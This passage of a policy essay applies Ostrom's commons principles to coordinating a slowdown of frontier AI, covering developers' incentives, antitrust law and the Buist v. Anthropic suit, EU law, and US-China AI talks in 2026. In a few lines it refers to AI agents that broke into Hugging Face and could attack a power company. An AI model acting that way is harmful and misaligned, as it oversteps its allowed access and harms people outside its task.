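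These beliefs change what a delay is worth. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out a company valued at $1.5 trillion. If its managers think a joint delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the delay is worth $15 billion to the owners, or nearly three months' revenue for Anthropic. If they think it would lower the chance by a tenth of a point, it is worth $1.5 billion, or about eight days' revenue. Two companies with the same finances could therefore disagree about whether to sign an agreement to delay.

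### Three rules and who would accept them

A simple example shows how the form of a rule divides developers. A leader advances at a steady speed. A fast follower starts three months behind but moves half as fast again, and a slow follower starts eight months behind and moves at the leader's speed. They consider three rules:

- an equal delay, under which everyone stops for six months and then resumes at the old speed;
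- a capability ceiling, under which nobody goes more than three months beyond the leader's starting point;
- a fixed lead, under which the leader moves at half speed and no follower may come closer to it than at the start.

The table shows each developer's position after a year, in months of progress beyond the leader's starting point.

| Rule | Leader | Fast follower | Slow follower |
|---|---|---|---|
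| None | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| Equal delay | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Capability ceiling | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed lead | 6 | 3 | −2 |

Without a rule, the leader loses first place, so any of the three rules improves its position, and the fixed lead improves it most. The fast follower would give up first place under any of the rules, so it would agree to one only if it feared a disaster enough or if the others compensated it. The slow follower does best under the ceiling, which lets it catch up with the others.

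Now suppose the fast follower moves only at the leader's speed. Without any rule, the leader would finish the year three months ahead, and a ceiling would take that lead away. In this example, the ceiling is the rule that holds back the most dangerous systems furthest and the one a confident leader has most reason to refuse.

None of the companies has said which of these rules it would sign, but their interests suggest some answers. An equal delay would hurt Google least and OpenAI most, particularly if it began just before OpenAI planned to release a model. A ceiling would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google, because they depend on selling better models than their competitors, and price competition would grow once several companies had reached the same level. Anthropic has already lost about $600 million of revenue in one quarter to lower prices and discounts. SpaceX and the Chinese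 companies that trail the leaders would probably favor a ceiling and reject a fixed lead.

Uncertainty about who will be ahead might make agreement easier, as uncertainty about how the judge would rule did in the Raymond Basin. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026 and then regained momentum, while Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%. A company that can't tell whether it will be ahead or behind in a year has some reason to accept a delay that applies equally to all developers.

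Developers could also copy the exchange pool and let a company that is badly hurt by a limit rent part of another's training allowance. In a basin, such a trade leaves total pumping unchanged. In AI, it could make things worse, because a developer might combine several allowances to train one far more capable model.

### Whether the leaders are protecting their position

When a leading developer proposes a slowdown, rivals and critics can suspect it of wanting to keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this charge against Amodei's September plan, calling it "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Amodei wanted the government to require the kind of testing that Anthropic already did, at a time when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his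 commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

Anthropic can answer that it accepted embedded evaluators and a training delay without waiting for its competitors, and that the delay gives them time to catch up. A company interested only in its lead would be unlikely to do that. But the delay is short, and Anthropic announced it 12 days after pricing its shares. In February it had also dropped an earlier promise to pause alone, which fits Karpf's prediction that it would revise its commitments when they got in its way.

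A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Pasadena's lawsuit protected the city's water supply, and the settlement gave the largest share to the largest pumper, but it also stopped the overuse. The effect on smaller users was mixed. They received firm rights that they could sell, and most did, eventually leaving 17 active producers, nearly all of them municipal or private water companies. A fixed lead in AI would probably concentrate the industry too, and it would shut out newcomers without giving them any rights to sell.

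The leading developers' willingness to accept a rule that removes their advantage would be better evidence of their motives than their speeches. It would be hard to accuse a leader of locking in its position if it supported a ceiling and let others catch up.

### People with no place in the group

In Ostrom's long-lasting cases, an irrigator who neglected his canal soon had a dry field. The users also lived side by side and expected their children to inherit the land, so they suffered from their own bad rules. Most of the people AI could harm have no such ties to its developers. They might lose their savings when a criminal uses a model to break into their bank, or lose their jobs to a model they have never used.

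Olson argued that a member pays for a collective good only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, developers could jointly reject a precaution that mostly protects other people. Suppose a delay would cost the developers $20 billion and prevent an expected $100 billion of harm, a tenth of which would fall on them. They would be spending $20 billion to avoid $10 billion of harm to themselves, so they would reject the delay even though its benefit to the world would be five times its cost. Better monitoring and penalties would not change the result, because the developers would have no agreement to enforce.

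A well-organized group can also agree on rules that make outsiders worse off. It might keep reports of accidents private, define an accident narrowly or, if antitrust law did not stop it, use a safety pact to keep prices high. This is easier for a small group. If five developers gained $1 billion each from a rule that cost a billion customers $5 apiece, each developer would have good reason to lobby for it and hardly any customer would have reason to object.

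Even Ostrom's successful water users moved some of their problems elsewhere. Pasadena helped found the district that brought Colorado River water to Los Angeles, and parts of the Raymond Basin later relied on imported water. Other people who needed that river had no vote in the basin's agreement.

Developers' interests overlap with the public's more for some harms than for others. An accident such as the break-in at Hugging Face damages the developer's reputation and invites lawsuits, so companies have their own reasons to prevent it. Misuse may hurt them less, especially when nobody can tell which model a criminal used. Job loss can be a selling point, because some customers buy a model to employ fewer people. A pact among developers might therefore make progress on escaped models without doing anything about unemployment.

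Outsiders also differ in how exposed they are and how much power they have. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that a few countries build frontier AI while many others mainly use systems built elsewhere, which leaves decisions about safety to a small number of governments and companies.

### Karpf's objection to self-policing

Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself, however sincere its leaders are. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the threat of heavy fines gives them their power. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

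He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he expects the money to come from people who have also invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much while sitting beside Anthropic's staff and doing similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually, which gives them a reason to be polite to the company. METR refuses payment from developers, but that does not remove the difference in salaries. Barring evaluators from working for a company for several years after they inspect it would help, though it might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

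Karpf's objection goes too far as a general claim about monitoring. Ostrom found that compliance was high in her long-lasting cases even though no outside authority enforced the rules day to day. But the guards in those cases protected the users from one another. OpenAI has an interest in whether Anthropic keeps a promise to delay, so it would want a strict evaluator at Anthropic. Neither company has the same interest in a strict evaluator for harms to people outside the group, and both might prefer a lenient one. Ostrom's evidence therefore supports self-policing much better for promises that developers make to each other than for promises they make to the public.

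A catastrophe would kill the developers too, which gives them a stake in preventing it that a polluting factory's owners often lack. That stake has not stopped Amodei from building AI that he thinks has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He may believe that the danger would be no smaller if Anthropic stopped alone, in which case a joint agreement could still appeal to him. Developers have much less at stake in harms short of catastrophe, because they can survive a fraud or a power cut that ruins thousands of other people.

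Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Karpf cites Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for the view that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible. In the $20 billion delay example, developers that had to pay for half of the harm would save $50 billion by delaying, so they would agree to it. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers, as the nuclear operators' insurer does.

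Liability works less well for the largest disasters. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners could lose no more than 15% of that amount. Insurance may not cover the rest, since Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No court could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone. Liability therefore works best for harms that are common enough to insure and small enough to pay for.

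Another remedy is to give outsiders a say before anything goes wrong. Ostrom's third design principle calls for participation by most people "affected by the operational rules". In a village, the people affected were nearly the same as those who used the resource, but in AI they include workers, hospitals, banks and countries that build no frontier models.

According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' interests with those of people its conduct materially affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of its directors, while the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But the affected people do not choose the trustees, and Delaware law lets sizeable stockholders, but not the public, sue over how directors balance these interests.

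A pact among developers could go further by giving public representatives a vote on the choice of evaluators and on any change that loosened a rule. The representatives would need their own technical staff and the right to see evaluators' findings so that they didn't have to rely on the companies to tell them what was dangerous. The West Basin's water association let interested outsiders read its minutes and studies, which took little effort and made it harder for members to settle matters quietly. Developers would have to withhold some details about security and training methods, but they could publish which rules they had considered and how each company had voted.

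## Antitrust law and the developers' right to organize

Joint evaluators, shared deposits and published votes would all require agreements among rival companies. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, such agreements can be illegal. Ostrom's seventh principle, that governments do not challenge users' right to make their own rules, is therefore harder for AI developers to satisfy than it was for most of the villages she studied.

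Officials can satisfy the principle by leaving the users' rules alone, without endorsing them or helping to enforce them. Ostrom thought that if officials gave fishers' rules even this minimal recognition, the fishers might be able to enforce the rules themselves. But if officials assume that only the government can make rules, anyone who wants to escape the fishers' rules can ask the government to overturn them.

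### Unrecognized rules in Nova Scotia

One of Ostrom's examples was a harbour in southwestern Nova Scotia that the researcher Anthony Davis called Port Lameron. Its fishers worked the inshore waters from small boats, as earlier generations had. They had their own rules about who could fish the harbour's grounds and where each kind of gear could go, and they defended the grounds against boats from elsewhere.

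Federal fisheries officials did not recognize these rules. They regarded the Atlantic fisheries as open to everyone and therefore in need of government control, and they wanted one system of licences and regulations for the whole coast. Ostrom rated the Port Lameron fishery as fragile. Its fishers had clear boundaries and watched one another, but an outsider they turned away could appeal to officials who did not recognize those boundaries.

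Official acceptance is not enough for a group to succeed, since most of the failed communities in Cox and colleagues' review also had it. But its absence can endanger a group that meets many of the other conditions, as in Port Lameron. AI developers may be in a worse position than Port Lameron's fishers, because a court could order them to abandon a pact and pay damages for having followed it.

### How American courts judge agreements among rivals

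Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to prove that there was an agreement. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. An agreement need not be written or signed. Courts can infer one from what companies say and do, although similar behaviour alone is not enough.

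Courts then choose a test. They condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, meaning without hearing any justification. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can respond by showing that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

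The choice of test matters a great deal for a joint pause, because a promise to stop developing and releasing products looks like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case, which concerned limits on televised college football, because teams can't play a sport without agreeing on some restraints, but the NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to get the rule of reason applied on the same grounds, since they have been producing models for years without agreeing on a pace.

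A safety justification might not help the developers under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true. It held that the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition, and that Congress had already judged competition to be good for the public. Anyone who wanted an exception for an industry had to persuade Congress. The Court added that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Sherman Act.

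This precedent is a problem for the developers because the case for pacing is that competition itself has become too dangerous. Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat frontier AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is in the scale of the harm.

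### From separate pauses to a formal pact

Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and look for ways to make it safe, and developers resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Developers could adopt the scheme in several forms, which carry different legal risks.

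| Form of pause | What companies promise | Antitrust risk in Felstead's analysis | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Low | Rivals may keep going |
| Common auditor | Each signs its own contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Between the two | All the important developers have to sign |
| Formal pact | Each promises the others that it will pause | High; a court might condemn it outright | A court could stop it |
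| Legal duty | Nothing to one another; a statute requires the pause | Largely removed | Congress has to pass it |

The common auditor keeps the companies from contracting directly with one another, but this may not protect them from antitrust liability. Felstead points out that one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us made separate arrangements with toy manufacturers to keep popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs. Each manufacturer agreed only if its competitors did too, and an appeals court upheld the finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with one another. Developers would probably insist on the same condition, since none wants to pause alone.

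Felstead applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a leading safety-conscious project and start assisting it. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he noted that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing. But it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, and their arrangement might then count as an illegal agreement to limit output.

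### When the rules become the evidence

Felstead's most important point is that a pause would need commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification, and consequences for defecting to work, and that these same features would prove an agreement. Ostrom's principles call for most of them. If three developers placed deposits with a neutral party, their contract would have to state the speed limit, the evaluator's duties and the fine for each breach. A plaintiff with a copy would need little more to show that the companies had agreed, and to what.

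Like a self-governing group, a price-fixing cartel has to agree on limits, detect cheating and punish it, and antitrust law is meant to make each of these harder. Sellers in Fonseca and Normann's experiment charged much more when they could talk to each other, and the law is designed to limit such talk among real sellers. This benefits customers, but it can also keep AI developers from agreeing on a safe pace of development.

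Developers can still do a lot separately. A company can set its own limit, invite an evaluator to check its compliance and publish the result, as Anthropic has partly done with its training delay and embedded evaluators. A second company that sees this can independently do the same, and can speed up again if the first breaks its commitment. None of this necessarily requires an agreement, so companies can still legally use the crude threat central to the repeated-game models, which is to return to racing.

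Companies acting separately would find it much harder to reproduce the small, agreed fines that Ostrom found in lasting commons. They also have no lawful way to decide together what counts as a breach. They would have to copy one another's restraint without negotiating, which the larger groups in the market experiments rarely managed.

### The request for a waiver and *Buist v. Anthropic*

Amodei wrote in his September essay that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, as Stan (2026) recounts in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

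On 18 September four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct, and treble damages (three times the proven loss). The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally protect such lobbying even when competitors do it together.

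The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the proposal. It relies on no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to, because even a sincere fear might not be a defence.

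A proposal to a competitor can be illegal even if it is made in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a public call with analysts to signal to the company's only rival how the two could end a price war. The FTC relied on a law under which an invitation to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it.

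The plaintiffs in *Buist* have to show more than an invitation to slow down, and the vague endorsements of Amodei's essay are weak evidence of an agreement. Lehane's statement is better evidence of contact between the companies, but companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have difficulty showing that subscribers lost anything. Google DeepMind kept releasing models quickly that autumn, and it is hard to put a price on a model that a company might have released sooner.

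Even so, the possible damages are large. If 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a jury finds that a six-month slowdown made their subscriptions worth 10% less, they have lost $600 million. Tripling raises the damages to $1.8 billion, and the subscribers can collect all of it from any one of the companies. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about ten days. A company that feared a catastrophe might accept the risk, but Felstead also expects developers' lawyers to worry about years of litigation and further suits by state attorneys general. The most blatant violations of section 1 are also crimes, and executives can go to prison for them.

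The suit was still at an early stage on 3 October, when Levine (2026) updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. No court had certified a class, the step that would let the four plaintiffs represent other subscribers.

The Trump administration has been mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. "Moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors. Such an exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei described in September.

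Some officials see the race as a benefit. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, called it a blessing to have "at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was arguing against antitrust intervention, but an official who values this competition has little reason to permit an agreement that would reduce it. Another senior American official was more open and said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

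### Whether existing law leaves enough room

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety agreements needed special protection. It published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, though many of them thought government guidance would help. One suggested that a standards organization could deal with safety concerns under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that companies already have several legal routes to collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

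They are probably right about shared tests, incident reports and technical standards, which leave companies free to compete. Felstead also thinks most safety collaborations might survive in court, but he worries that uncertainty deters companies from trying. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, although both also had trade secrets to protect. Lehane's statement suggests that, by the following September, legal fears had not stopped the leading developers from talking.

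The argument that existing law is enough is weaker for an agreed slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts objected to any approach that would let agencies or courts weigh lost competition against safety, a balancing that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out. That expert preferred guidance, which officials can amend or withdraw more easily than a statute.

The Justice Department and the FTC were revising their guidelines on collaboration among competitors as of July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies withdrew the previous guidelines, which dated from 2000, in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for AI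 safety work. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

Guidance would show companies what federal officials intend to do, but it would not bind states or private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, who could still sue. Guidance would help most with projects that are already likely to be legal.

### Safe harbours and the fear of a pretext

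Only Congress can give firmer protection, and Felstead describes two existing laws it could build on. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research case by case, and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead would allow only temporary restrictions that have a demonstrable link to reducing risk and a public review process. The other law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption could let developers share information about dangerous abilities they discover in their models, but it would not let them agree to slow down together.

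Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane also support legislation. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), they discuss a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Earlier in 2026, some senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Congress had not enacted an exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint in September.

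Opponents of an antitrust exemption suspect that the companies want protection from competition more than they want safety. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), the chair, Ferguson, says his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulations could keep newcomers out, and an exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

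Other industries have given antitrust authorities reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using joint research to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep a plastic alternative out of the association's widely used code. Companies could misuse an AI safety pact in the same way, for instance by classifying a rival's cheaper product as unsafe.

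This danger would remain even if the companies' current leaders were sincere, because the exemption would outlast them. Congress could reduce the danger by refusing to protect any discussion of prices or customers, requiring the companies to publish their agreement, and ending the protection automatically after a year or two. Those terms would barely restrict honest developers, so developers' reactions to them would help show which ones are honest.

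### Rules by statute

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, they could comply without agreeing among themselves. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public. However, Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

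A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem, but the developers would no longer control the rules. Ostrom valued rules made by users partly because users know their resource and can change a rule that works badly. Congress might take years to amend a threshold that a new training method had made obsolete. However, a statute would bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pact, and the people at risk from AI could vote for the legislators who wrote the statute.

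Some arrangements combine self-governance with public oversight. The water users of the Raymond Basin drafted limits on their own water use, and a court made them binding. American stockbrokers have an industry body, FINRA, that writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission generally has to approve its rules. AI developers could similarly draft rules for pacing AI development, with a public agency to approve them and hear objections from customers and smaller rivals.

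Official oversight can shield bad rules from antitrust law as well as good ones. For generations, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged investors fixed commissions. An investor sued, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's authority over those rates protected the exchange from the antitrust laws. The Commission abolished the fixed rates that year. An agency that approved a pact among AI developers would need enough independence to end the pact when it no longer improved safety.

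### European competition law

Article 101 of the European Union's treaty, the EU's main rule on agreements among companies, prohibits agreements that restrict competition, specifically including those that limit technical development. An agreement is exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

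European officials have sometimes counted benefits to society as a whole. In 1999 the European Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing their least efficient washing machines. It estimated that the environmental benefit was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A pact to add safeguards to AI models would resemble the washing-machine agreement. A general slowdown would be harder to defend, because it could also delay improvements that make models safer.

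The EU's top antitrust official does not seem eager to make that exception. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the official sees competition as part of the remedy for AI risk. Competition may reduce risks that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, because customers can switch to a better product, but they can't easily punish a company for risks it creates inside its own laboratory.

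### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer that sets a limit by itself avoids section 1 of the Sherman Act, but a government can still refuse to accept it. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

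Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

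The government has a serious argument, since voters elect governments to decide how to use force, and a military has reason to distrust a supplier that could change how a system behaves. The dispute also concerned one company's terms for one customer, so it is not a direct test of whether officials would tolerate a pact among developers. But Port Lameron's fishers faced neglect, whereas here the government penalized a developer that insisted on its own limits. Other developers may now hesitate to set similar limits. If several had jointly refused to sell without them, the Pentagon would have found it harder to turn to a competitor, but the companies might have faced a charge of illegal boycott.

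## Whether the United States, China and a few other states form such a group

American and Chinese developers are each subject to their own country's laws, but no authority stands above the two governments. If the United States and China want limits on AI that bind them both, they have to make, monitor and enforce those limits themselves, as the villagers Ostrom studied did with their own rules.

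### From villages to the whole world

Ostrom thought her findings applied to states as well as villages. In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, she and the political scientist Michael McGinnis argue that local and global problems are often similar in substance and share the same logic.

*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes what gets harder at a global scale. More participants have to agree, and people from different cultures find it harder to recognize a shared interest. Conditions change so fast that old lessons lose their value. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so any government can hold out for special terms. People also can't move elsewhere if they ruin the atmosphere, as villagers sometimes could after ruining a pasture. An agreement between two states avoids the problem of having many participants, but not the other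 problems.

*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz et al., 2003), which Ostrom co-wrote, says that shared resources are easier to govern when monitoring is easy, change is moderate, and users meet often, can easily keep outsiders away and support enforcement. Few places meet all of these conditions, so institutions have to make up for the missing ones. The article recommends dialogue among scientists, officials and interested parties, several overlapping layers of institutions, and rules that people can revise as they learn.

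In *Design Principles for Global Commons*, Paul Stern (2011) examined how well Ostrom's eight principles suit global resources and risky new technologies. Villagers who share a resource take from it deliberately and soon see the effect. With a new technology, the harm is usually a by-product, it may fall on people far away, and there may be no second chance to learn from it. Stern concluded that the principles still had considerable validity but needed some changes.

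Stern kept monitoring, but wanted independent monitors who answer to everyone with a stake, including people who only bear the risk. He broadened participation so that affected people would help choose both the rules and the questions scientists study. He also kept nested organization, and thought the higher levels should help the lower ones take part. He added investment in science, because users can't observe a global risk directly, and planning for change, because rules can become outdated as technology develops. Excluding outsiders has little place in his list because a global risk affects everyone.

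A pact whose monitors answered only to Washington and Beijing would have a serious gap by Stern's standard. It might reassure the two governments but leave the rest of the world uninformed.

### How well the two governments fit

The United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The two governments also expect to deal with each other indefinitely. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and in September they confirmed plans for a fourth meeting that year, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

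Leaders are less permanent than the states they run. An American president serves at most eight years, and a successor can quickly reverse a policy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. China therefore has reason to doubt that an American promise will outlast the president who made it.

The two governments also fall short on shared concern, the most important trait on Ostrom's second list. In September Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, and he has since accepted the need for some guardrails but not the case for slowing down.

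Trust is also low. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The American and Chinese militaries each prepare for a possible war with the other and hide much of what they do with AI, so even a government that wanted to prove its restraint would hesitate to show its rival the evidence.

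### States with leverage and states with only exposure

A few other states control things that frontier developers need. The chipmaker TSMC is in Taiwan, and ASML, whose machines print the chips, is in the Netherlands. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory used with AI chips. Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking, and Germany makes the mirrors for ASML's machines.

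Any of these states could slow the supply of new chips, though chips already in data centres would keep working. The states would find it hard to use this power against the United States, because Taiwan depends on American weapons and ASML's machines contain American parts. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, a policy the United States pressed for. So far, these states' leverage has mostly added to that of the United States.

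The European Union can influence developers because a company that wants European customers has to follow European law. Britain has a government institute that tests frontier models, and legal authority over developers' staff in London. Most other countries have no comparable means of influence. Their banks and hospitals may depend on American or Chinese models, and an AI accident abroad could reach them within hours, but the American and Chinese governments do not need their consent to act.

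### What the governments agreed in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by it. The American account listed practical deals, while China presented a doctrine. Academics also disagreed about what the visit achieved on technology. A sociologist quoted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called it "almost unfruitful" in that field, whereas a commentary from Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

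The two governments' accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in September match more closely. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses almost the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

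Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government can use the channel to report an accident but doesn't have to. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, though Beijing might not believe it.

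The White House wanted to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The accounts of the November talks in Shenzhen differ more. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. He said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

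Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, or the exchange that the dialogue was due to hold that month. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. That promise is much narrower and easier to interpret than the understanding on "major military actions". Nobody has said what counts as major, or whether a person who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved".

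American export controls are much more concrete. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the limits shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States enforces the controls with inspectors and fines, but they bind the companies that sell chips, and China never agreed to them. They also differ from Ostrom's graduated sanctions, because China can't get them lifted by being more careful with AI. They are meant to preserve an American lead, so Beijing has reason to see them as part of the race.

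China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals required for many high-technology products, and suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. Each side can therefore hurt the other badly, but neither has tied that threat to a rule about AI safety.

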